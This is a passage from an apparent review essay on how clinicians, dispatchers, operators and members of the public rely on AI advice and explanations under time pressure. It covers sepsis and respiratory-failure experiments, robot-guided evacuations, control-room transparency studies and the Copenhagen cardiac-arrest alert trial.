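The simulated trauma AI made isolated mistakes, but a model can also have a systematic bias, which an explanation is supposed to reveal. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations do so in an experiment about patients with acute respiratory failure, published in *JAMA* in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants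 in 13 American states.

Each clinician read nine cases online and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). To establish a baseline, two of the cases came without AI predictions, according to Physician's Weekly (2023). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that baseline accuracy was about 73%.

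Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw predictions and explanations from a reasonably accurate model. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop.

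These figures give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a model behaved like the biased one for more than about 28% of patients and like the accurate one for the rest, clinicians would do better without it. A hospital might not notice, because the model could still look accurate on average.

The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays. In an example on the Michigan Engineering news site, a yellow patch covers the left lung and fades to green and blue at its edges. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, the researchers designed the bias to be obvious, and the biased model's explanations contained irrelevant information. Even so, the explanations did little to offset the loss of accuracy.

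This result does not fit well with the theory that explanations reduce overreliance when they make mistakes easy to spot, because a clinician should be able to see at a glance that a map has marked something irrelevant. But the clinician also has to know that the colours show what influenced the model, and to conclude that a prediction based on the wrong thing deserves less weight. Jabbour similarly says that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Training might help with that, and formats that require less interpretation could still work.

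### Sepsis doses with and without an explanation

Doctors treating sepsis must decide how much fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. There is often no agreed right dose, and too much or too little of either can be fatal. A system called the AI Clinician, trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, recommends doses of both.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses for each patient's next hour of treatment. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, some with the AI's doses, and some with the AI's doses and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

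Seeing the AI's doses shifted the fluid prescription by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice, and by 85 ml when an explanation was added. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with and without an explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted the fluid prescription by 70 ml, which was not statistically significant.

So the explanation did not make the advice more influential. The researchers could not tell whether the prescriptions were better or worse, because they had no correct dose to compare them with. Their measure also counted shifts in either direction, so it shows the advice's influence more than clinicians' agreement with it.

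The explanation's format may have been part of the reason. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient was most typical of her group. It therefore explained why the software had put her in that group, but not why the dose suited the group. Some doctors also said the listed features made no physiological sense.

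Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, which is another reason to distrust questionnaires. Dermatologists showed a similar gap between attitude and performance in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. AI support raised their accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

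### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The same team then built a more realistic test in a simulated intensive-care room, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Doctors examined each of six patients, chose doses, and then saw an AI recommendation and four kinds of explanation together on a large screen. The researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves, making four safe and two unsafe, with extreme doses.

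Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors whether they would stop an AI recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who only asked for a senior opinion.

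The 54-point gap shows that the doctors could tell safe from unsafe advice fairly well. But they failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, even though the unsafe doses were meant to look wrong to most clinicians. A subtler error would presumably get past more of them.

Unsafe advice would hopefully also be much rarer in practice than one recommendation in three. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and doctors behaved in the same way, only about 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Doctors would mostly be overriding acceptable advice, and their employer might be tempted to discourage overrides, including necessary ones.

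Doctors could reject an unsafe dose and still move their own prescription towards it. Their vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were further from what the doctors had initially chosen. As a proportion of that distance, the change did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would limit the harm if a senior colleague were available.

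*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined where the doctors looked. Eye-tracking glasses worked properly for 19 of them. The doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 704 times when the advice was safe and 962 times when it was unsafe, an increase of 37%. The average for the explanations rose from 75 to 94, but this increase was not statistically significant.

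The researchers conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect doctors from unsafe advice. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. An increase of a quarter is not negligible, and the researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of that size. Every doctor also saw all four explanations, so the study could not show how many unsafe recommendations they would have stopped without them. The doctors' ratings again did not match their behaviour, since they did not look more at the explanations they called useful.

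### Adjusting advice instead of accepting or rejecting it

A prescription can vary in many ways, so a doctor can follow part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat real sepsis cases. An interactive display charted each patient's condition over time and showed the AI Clinician's advice. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and some relied on at least part of it in every decision. A third group accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, following some parts and changing or delaying others. For example, a doctor might accept the vasopressor but wait an hour before giving more fluid.

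Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI, but did not appear to make them agree with it more often. As in the prescribing experiment, there was no right answer, so more agreement would not have meant better treatment.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026), a successor to that study, does judge the quality of the decisions. The researchers first tested a newer model on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations seemed better than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely or several organs showed abnormal signs. A hospital that looked only at the overall result would not have known that the model was weakest in the cases where doctors most needed help.

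The team then gave each of 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. One randomly chosen case came without AI advice. In the others, a third of the physicians saw one recommended treatment, a third saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw up to three options to avoid. The last two formats were supposed to leave more room for the physician's own judgement and so reduce overreliance.

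| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format differed significantly from having no advice, although the single recommendation came close. Physicians who saw it were right 56.3% of the time, which is remarkable because the advice itself was right less than a third of the time and physicians without advice were right less than half the time.

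Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to what they call advice adaptation. They placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressor on the other, and checked whether physicians chose the AI's treatment, a neighbouring one or something else. Physicians who saw the AI's advice chose its exact treatment more often than unaided colleagues, by about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good. But they chose neighbouring treatments less often when the advice was good and, it seems, more often when it was poor. The researchers infer that physicians adjusted weak advice selectively.

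A simpler explanation may be that every physician moves part of the way towards the AI's treatment, whatever its quality. Good advice tends to be close to what they would have chosen, so a small move takes them from a treatment near the AI's to the AI's own. Poor advice is further away, so the same move only takes them to a treatment near the AI's. This would produce much the same pattern even if no physician recognised that the advice was poor. Moving part of the way could also improve decisions, because a compromise between two imperfect opinions is often better than either.

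The benefit also depends on how far the AI's advice is from the right treatment. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a neighbouring treatment were far more likely to be right than those who chose a more distant one, so the AI's mistakes in these cases were mostly close to the right answer. If an AI recommended an extreme dose, like those in the simulated ward, moving partway towards it would be dangerous.

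The options formats also had drawbacks. Some physicians found it frustrating to see conflicting treatments presented with similar confidence, and 23 said they would rather know what to do than what to avoid. Seven physicians, five of them in the single-recommendation group, wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient. Their comments, though few, are consistent with those from the trauma staff.

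### Which experiments measured calibration

Researchers can learn about calibration from an experiment only if some of the advice is wrong and they have a standard for judging the advice. The table compares the experiments on these two points.

| Participants and decision | What the researchers varied | Was any advice wrong? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 trauma staff, transfusion and neurosurgery | Synthesis, recommendation | Yes, a quarter | Correct decisions |
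| 457 hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | Biased or accurate model, heat maps | Yes, by design | Correct diagnoses |
| 86 doctors, sepsis doses | Source of advice, list of factors | No standard | Change in dose |
| 38 doctors, simulated sepsis ward | Safe or unsafe advice | Yes, a third | Advice stopped |
| 24 clinicians, sepsis cases | Explanations | No standard | Agreement and confidence |
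| 228 physicians, complex sepsis | One recommendation or several options | Yes, mostly | Expert-rated treatment |

Four of the six experiments therefore provide evidence about calibration, and the other two measured only influence or agreement. But only the respiratory-failure experiment compared the same faulty advice with and without an explanation. The case against explanations in acute care depends heavily on that one experiment, which used heat maps, a format that had already done poorly in other tests. None of the six tested a short reason that staff could check with one question or one look at the patient.

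The trauma experiment, which used a countdown clock, came closest to the pace of an emergency call. Festor and colleagues put no time pressure on their doctors, who spent more than five minutes on each patient. In the two largest sepsis experiments, doctors typically took 80 to 106 seconds per decision. That is quick for intensive care, but a dispatcher would read an alert while talking to the caller.

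Experience made little difference to how clinicians used the AI's advice. In the prescribing experiment, more experienced doctors followed the AI about as closely as less experienced ones. In the simulated ward, junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. Juniors asked for help much more often, 70% of the time compared with 28% for seniors. For inexperienced staff, quick access to a supervisor may be a better safeguard than another panel on the screen.

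Another approach is to have the software leave uncertain cases to physicians. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared physicians with a model at reading chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Physicians were more accurate than the model where its confidence was low, and the model was often more accurate where physicians were unsure. The earlier formula for confidence scores requires this condition. A strategy in which the model read each X-ray first and left the uncertain ones to physicians did better than either alone. The study compared ways to divide the work, so it does not show how physicians would behave if they received only the cases that were difficult for the model.

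## Experiments under time pressure, in evacuations and in control rooms

Few of the acute-care experiments put participants under time pressure, apart from the trauma experiment with its countdown clock. Other researchers have varied the time available, mostly with members of the public doing artificial tasks. Their results suggest that people in a hurry tend to stay close to whichever came first, the AI's advice or their own answer. Researchers know much less about how explanations affect people in a hurry, because these experiments did not compare hurried people who saw explanations with hurried people who saw none.

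### When the advice comes first

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block of questions, and could not move on early.

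To test whether people would correct the AI, the researchers took eight medium-difficulty cases that it had predicted correctly and showed participants the opposite prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend was statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 27 percentage points for the effect of 15 extra seconds.

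In the other 28 cases, participants rejected only about 10% of the predictions, regardless of how much time they had. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong in seven of those cases. Extra time therefore seems to have helped people correct the AI's mistakes mainly when they knew enough to recognise them. The researchers had also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, although only 58% of the predictions they saw in the test were right. An accurate figure might have made them more willing to disagree.

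In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tried to give participants more time where it would help most. Some participants got 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Participants also saw three facts that the AI lacked, so they had a real chance of catching its errors. The table shows how often participants were right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

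| Support | Time for these cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI's prediction | 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI's prediction | 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| AI's prediction | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI's prediction, labelled as low confidence | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference here. People who saw the wrong prediction did about 24 points worse than people who saw none, when both had 25 seconds. Those who also saw the confidence label did significantly better than the other groups with an AI, but no group saw the label without the extra time, so the experiment cannot separate the label's effect from that of the combination. Across all 40 cases, every group, including the one without an AI, was right between 61% and 62% of the time.

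Changing the time limit without explanation may even have done some harm. When the AI's confidence was high, people who got 10 seconds for those cases agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% among people who had 18 seconds for every case. If haste simply made people follow advice, the group with less time should have agreed more often. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these participants had become suspicious of the AI because they got more time only when its confidence was low. An employer who wants dispatchers to take longer over doubtful alerts should probably tell them which alerts are doubtful.

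### When the user answers first

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that participants were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision, which looks like the opposite effect. Participants either estimated quantities or answered spatial reasoning questions, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The effect of having longer to study the problem beforehand depended on the task. Participants generally kept their first answers.

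Mastrianni and colleagues point out that anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, could explain both results. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1974 that people adjust away from an anchor but stop too soon, and later researchers attributed this to the effort that adjusting takes. People who have less time adjust less. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment the anchor was the AI's prediction, so people in a hurry were less likely to correct it when it was wrong. In Cao and colleagues' experiment the anchor was the person's own answer, so time pressure made people more likely to keep that answer whether the advice was good or bad.

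Rastogi and colleagues describe such biases with a formula. Suppose a user has to decide whether a student will fail. Her odds of failure are

*E*<sup>α</sup> × *A*<sup>β</sup> × *P*<sup>γ</sup>,

where *E* is how strongly the facts of the case point to failure, *A* is how strongly the AI's prediction does, and *P* is the odds she started with. A user who weighs everything correctly has all three exponents equal to 1. If β is greater than 1, she is anchored on the AI. If γ is greater than 1, she gives too much weight to her earlier opinion.

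Suppose she starts with no opinion, the AI's prediction favours failure by three to one, and the facts favour a pass by four to one. The odds of failure should then be 3/4, so she should reject the prediction. If β is 1.5, the odds become 5.2/4 and she accepts it. Now suppose she answers first and thinks a pass is twice as likely as a failure. The same prediction should raise the odds of failure from 1/2 to 3/2, so she should switch. If γ is 2, the odds are only 3/4 and she keeps her answer.

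If this account is right, people in a hurry may rely too much on advice they see first, and too little on advice they see after giving their own answer. The better order would depend on whether the software or the user is more often right when they disagree. But the two experiments used different tasks and participants, so comparing them is a weak test of the account.

### Speed against accuracy

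Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues varied both the order and the time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), which makes it a better test. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. It also gave a reason, always an intermediate symptom that participants could check against the rules.

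In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw no timer, while others saw a countdown of the 20 minutes and a second timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. Choosing an inferior medicine counts as half a point in the accuracy score. Overreliance here is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people accepted.

| Support | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per case, no timer | Seconds per case, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
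|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | n/a | n/a |
| Advice before the user's answer | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after the user's answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per case and about as accurate, so they earned roughly 31% more points per minute. Without timers, showing the advice first made no significant difference to speed, accuracy or overreliance.

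When the AI's advice was shown first, overreliance rose significantly under time pressure, as the anchoring account predicts. The account also predicts that people who answered before seeing the advice would follow the AI less when hurried, but they accepted slightly more of its bad recommendations (a rise that Swaroop and colleagues call marginal). Perhaps hurried first answers are often guesses, which people give up easily. The timers also covered both the first answer and the revision, and Cao and colleagues' results suggest that haste affects the two stages differently.

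Overreliance rose by 18 points, but accuracy fell by only 3, partly because half of the AI's imperfect recommendations were medicines that still worked. Somebody with many patients waiting could sensibly accept an adequate treatment instead of searching for the best one.

The AI's reasons were easy to check, which should reduce overreliance according to the leading account of it. But they were much better at showing that a medicine was allowed than that it was the best. To find out whether a better one existed, participants had to work through the other rules, which the timer made harder. Similarly, a dispatcher can confirm noisy breathing with one question and still not have ruled out a seizure. All the participants who saw advice also saw reasons, so this experiment can't show whether the reasons reduced overreliance, increased it or had no effect.

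### Habits formed in a hurry

In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without timers. Once they had worked under time pressure, they stayed fast after the timers disappeared, which made the timed and untimed periods harder to compare. Overreliance on advice shown first did not rise significantly under time pressure. The lasting effect also suggests that testing software on people who have never had to hurry may be misleading. A dispatcher who has worked quickly for years may treat advice differently from a volunteer who is new to the task, even when there is no time pressure.

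People who accepted more bad advice in the first half of either experiment also tended to accept more in the second. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers split the 316 people into two groups by overreliance. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more overreliant group got 55% right when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The less overreliant group was about equally accurate either way and was faster with the advice first.

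An employer might therefore want to ask only some staff for their own answer first. To identify them, it would need a record of how each person had responded to wrong advice. Where emergencies are rare, that record would take years to build, though a training simulator could produce one sooner. Personality questionnaires would be a poor substitute, since none of the traits Swaroop and colleagues measured significantly predicted overreliance.

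Two later experiments also link pressure with reliance. In a pathology experiment with 28 participants, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that the weight of advice, meaning how far participants moved towards the AI's estimate, rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. This change was small, at about half of the way in both cases, and it does not show that participants followed more bad advice.

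*Raising the Stakes* (2025) varied the stakes of the decision. When the stakes were higher, people tended to abandon more of their correct answers after wrong advice, although this was only a trend. In general, people who took longer to decide were better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice, so they relied less on the AI without being better calibrated. They may have taken longer because they already doubted the AI. This pattern shifted when the stakes were raised, and there were signs that people then relied more on the AI even when it was wrong.

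Emergencies combine high stakes with little time, so both results suggest that people could rely on AI more in emergencies than in most laboratory tests. However, the acute-care clinicians described earlier often ignored AI advice, and experts under pressure may behave differently from members of the public solving puzzles.

### A robot that people had seen fail

In calm experiments, people usually trust an AI more when they have seen it perform better. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this also holds in an emergency. Volunteers first followed a robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room and circled there before reaching the right one. Later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit, although participants could leave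 the way they had come in.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it fail. The robot gave no reasons for its directions, so the result counts against the prediction that people will depend only on systems whose workings they can see. It also counts against the prediction that they will depend only on systems with a good record. Someone who began with no idea how reliable the robot was, and then saw it fail on its only trip, should have expected it to succeed about one time in three, which made the entrance a much better choice.

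The sample was small, so even if all 13 people who saw the failure followed the robot, as many as about 21% of similar people could still refuse. In a further test with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room whose doorway was blocked by furniture, and only two left by the way they had come in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that mistakes during the emergency itself were the only thing the researchers found that stopped people from following. Participants may have thought that getting lost on the way to a meeting was weak evidence of how a robot was programmed for emergencies.

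The setting may also have encouraged them to follow. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the researchers suggested that participants may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, thought the experiment required them to follow, or trusted technology more than most people because they were young students. In the researchers' earlier studies in virtual environments, people did not follow a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of real danger makes overtrust more likely, perhaps because frightened people hand over responsibility. The participants' behaviour alone fits both this explanation and the nearly opposite one, that they followed because they felt safe.

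*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* measures trust in a robot by the percentage of people who follow it. That percentage measures reliance, since a polite or confused person can follow a robot without trusting it.

Later work has qualified the 2016 result more than it has repeated it. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) described a virtual version of the experiment and planned to compare it with physical trials. In the simulation in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people had to choose between following a robot and following a crowd running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. People who are alone with a robot may follow it partly because they have nobody else to follow. Wagner, one of the researchers behind the 2016 experiment, still concluded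 in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not.

Other research suggests that reliance can persist after failure. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, including one by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who saw an AI make mistakes lowered their trust ratings more than their reliance. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk reduced stated trust in AI compared with human advice but had less effect on actual reliance. The evidence is thin, since only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to errors. But it suggests that an emergency service should not count on staff to stop following software that has begun to fail, so somebody has to monitor the software's performance and switch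 it off if necessary.

All of this is consistent with the argument that people ought to judge a system by its record. The volunteers who followed a faulty robot into the smoke would have been safer if they had judged it that way.

### Operators of unmanned vehicles and nuclear plants

The most favourable evidence for transparency comes from simulators in which people supervise automated machinery. Much of it builds on the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. The model divides what an automated assistant can display into three levels: its current goals and plans, its reasons, and its predictions, including how uncertain they are. All three levels are kinds of transparency, but only the second is an explanation.

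*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested these levels with people directing several unmanned vehicles in a simulator. For each mission, an assistant recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. The first display showed basic information about the plans, the second added the assistant's reasons, and the third added its uncertainty as well. Each participant completed eight missions with each display, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of those eight.

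Performance improved as the displays became more transparent. Participants got better at both using correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so their reliance was better calibrated and not just higher. They also reported more trust. Workload and response time did not increase, even though participants had more to read.

The assistant made mistakes because it did not account for outside information that the operator had, such as new intelligence or the commander's intentions. This may explain why the experiment turned out so much better than those with written reasons from LLMs, since an operator who could see what the assistant had considered could work out what it had missed. Rudin's argument about combining one's own information with a model's output concerns the same situation. The experiment is less relevant when the software and the dispatcher have the same information and the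 software has misjudged it.

*Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports experiments with crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. In the first two experiments, the displays showed what the automatic controls and protection systems attached to individual plant components were doing, and crews performed better with this information. In the third, the automation carried out whole operating procedures and had its own separate displays, and the benefit did not appear.

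The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the place where operators had to look for information about it, so either could explain the difference. A valve's automatic control has only a few states, which a display can show next to the valve. Software that carries out a procedure has a plan, a current step and a set of conditions for continuing, and operators have to look away from the plant to follow them. An emergency alert is more like the valve control if it appears beside the call transcript, and more like the procedure software if the dispatcher has to open another window to understand it.

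A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 controlled experiments on such displays. Transparency tended to improve operators' awareness of the situation and their performance without adding to their workload, at least when they responded to proposals or supervised the automation. Results varied with the task, the type of automation and how well the displays fitted into the operators' main screens. So neither Mercado and colleagues' findings nor a failure like the one in the third nuclear experiment was unusual.

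The reasons given to operators in these experiments were far more likely to be faithful than a heat map or an explanation written by an LLM. A display of a programmed controller can report what the controller is actually doing, and the researchers in the vehicle experiment chose the assistant's mistakes themselves. The experiments are therefore good evidence that operators can use accurate reasons quickly, but weak evidence that operators would benefit from the reasons that present methods can extract from a neural network.

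### A proposal for explanations of two to three seconds

*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that adjusts its explanations to the user's state of mind. Sensors would record brain activity, heartbeat, skin response and eye movements. The software would use these readings to estimate the user's workload, stress and mood, then combine the estimates with a score for its own recent performance to classify the user's trust as low, medium or high. It would then choose when to explain, how much detail to give, and whether to use speech, text or pictures.

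Under heavy workload, an explanation would last two to three seconds, or about five to seven words at an ordinary speaking rate. One of the researchers' examples is "Clear path detected. High certainty." A few words are enough to give a confidence level or one fact the user can check, such as "caller describes noisy breathing", but not an argument. The step-by-step reasons in the radiology experiment would take more than a minute to say aloud.

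Nobody has tested the proposal. Fernando and colleagues present a conceptual framework and leave building and evaluating it to future work, beginning with simulated emergencies. Their suggestion to use short messages seems sensible, and a service could try it without sensors.

The rules for estimating trust are more worrying. One classifies trust as low whenever workload is high or the user's mood is negative, so it would classify any busy dispatcher as distrusting the software. But in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people under time pressure accepted more bad advice, and the evacuees followed a robot they had seen fail. Software that misclassified their stress as distrust would try to raise their trust when they were already relying on it too much.

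The framework also recommends "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations" to restore trust when the AI is performing badly. A correction or an instruction to use a backup procedure could help, but reassurance would be dangerous, because people should trust software less when it is making mistakes. Fernando and colleagues do say that the system should match trust to performance and include safeguards against misplaced trust. A trial would therefore have to measure whether stressed users reject wrong advice, not only whether they trust the system more.

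## Trials and observation of AI alerts in working emergency services

There is little evidence about AI alerts from working emergency services. Such evidence avoids a weakness of simulator studies, in which volunteers know that nobody will die if they make a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026), Lee, Kim and Chang searched for studies published from 2021 to August 2026 and found only two randomised trials. In Copenhagen, alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest. In Sweden, advice about which patient should get the next ambulance seems to have helped a little. Neither trial tested whether giving reasons for the advice made a difference, so evidence about explanations in daily use comes mainly from interviews with hospital staff who work with AI sepsis alerts.

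### The Copenhagen trial

From September 2018 to December 2019, Blomberg and colleagues tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen, where the ambulance service covers 1.8 million people. Every second, the software recalculated the chance that the call concerned a cardiac arrest. When the chance passed a fixed threshold, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The researchers randomised calls rather than dispatchers, so the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts.

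The software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 as suspected cardiac arrests, of which 5,242 entered the trial. Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588, mostly because the national registry did not confirm an arrest. That left 654 confirmed arrests, all of which the software had flagged.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
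| Missed | 22 | 32 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Instructions for chest compressions begun | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For recognition, Blomberg and colleagues report P = .15, and a standard test on the counts in the table gives about .23, which is also not significant. The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points in recognition to a gain of about 7.

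The software nevertheless detected more arrests than the dispatchers did (85.0% against 77.5% of the 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed). Dispatchers detected a much higher share in the trial because it included only arrests that the software had flagged, which were usually easier for people to detect too.

In the study by Blomberg and colleagues, dispatchers missed 9.5% of flagged arrests when the alert was hidden and 6.9% when they saw it. If the two groups of calls were otherwise alike, the alerts helped dispatchers recognise about 27% of the arrests they would have missed. This estimate is very rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 70%. The trauma staff corrected a similar share of their mistakes, 23%, after correct advice. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, but these results don't show that dispatchers ignored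 them.

The software's alerts came on average about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest, and it flagged 54 arrests that they never recognised. It was therefore not only repeating what dispatchers already thought, which was the earlier worry about such models. But it processed the dispatcher's questions as well as the caller's answers, so it may still have responded to the questions of a dispatcher who was beginning to suspect an arrest.

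Dispatchers also sometimes recognised an arrest but did not give instructions for chest compressions. In the group with alerts, this happened in 90 arrests, four times as many as they missed. Some callers could not reach the patient, and more than a quarter worked in health care and may not have needed instructions. An alert would not have changed these circumstances, with or without an explanation.

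### What acting on every alert would have cost

Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were true, or about 4.6 false alerts for each true one (82.2 divided by 17.8). A dispatcher who knows nothing about a call except that an alert has appeared should send a full response only if catching a cardiac arrest is worth more than 4.6 needless responses, which it almost certainly is.

In practice the dispatcher has been listening to the call and has her own view. Dispatchers recognised most of the flagged arrests anyway, and had already sent a full cardiac arrest response to 2,764 of the 4,283 calls with false alerts. Heeding every alert would have made a difference only in the remaining calls, where it would have found 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each arrest. Over the 16 months of the trial, this meant roughly three extra ambulances a day, an increase of 2.7%, to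 recognise one more arrest every nine days.

So only 54 of the 1,573 alerts that would have changed the response were true, or about 3%. The real share may be somewhat higher, because Blomberg and colleagues also excluded some true alerts, such as those in repeat calls about the same patient. If a dispatcher with well-calibrated trust sees an alert but hears nothing suspicious, she should think the alert is probably wrong, even though the software detects more arrests than she does. Dismissing most such alerts therefore does not prove that the dispatchers trusted the software too little.

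Whether 28 needless ambulance responses per recognised arrest are too many depends on how often recognising an arrest saves the patient. If, hypothetically, it saved one patient in 20, each life saved would take about 560 needless responses, and other patients might die if the service was short of ambulances.

According to the trial report, a dispatcher who heeded an alert was to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. In the protocol that Amann and colleagues describe, she first asks the caller more questions, which takes far fewer resources. If the answers always revealed whether the patient was in cardiac arrest, dispatchers would find one more arrest for every 29 rounds of questions.

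Callers' answers can mislead dispatchers. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 62 studies of what helps and hinders dispatchers. The obstacle they found most often in these studies was agonal breathing, the gasping or snoring that occurs in 30% to 60% of cardiac arrests and that callers and dispatchers often mistake for normal breathing. A dispatcher who asks a second time whether the patient is breathing may get the same wrong answer. Asking the caller to describe each breath would probably work better.

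The same review cites an earlier finding that dispatchers recognise 79% of arrests on average, ranging from 46% to 98%. Copenhagen was about average. A service near the bottom of that range would have many more missed arrests for the software to find, so the ratio of 28 ambulances to one arrest does not apply everywhere.

### Why the result does not settle the dispute over explanations

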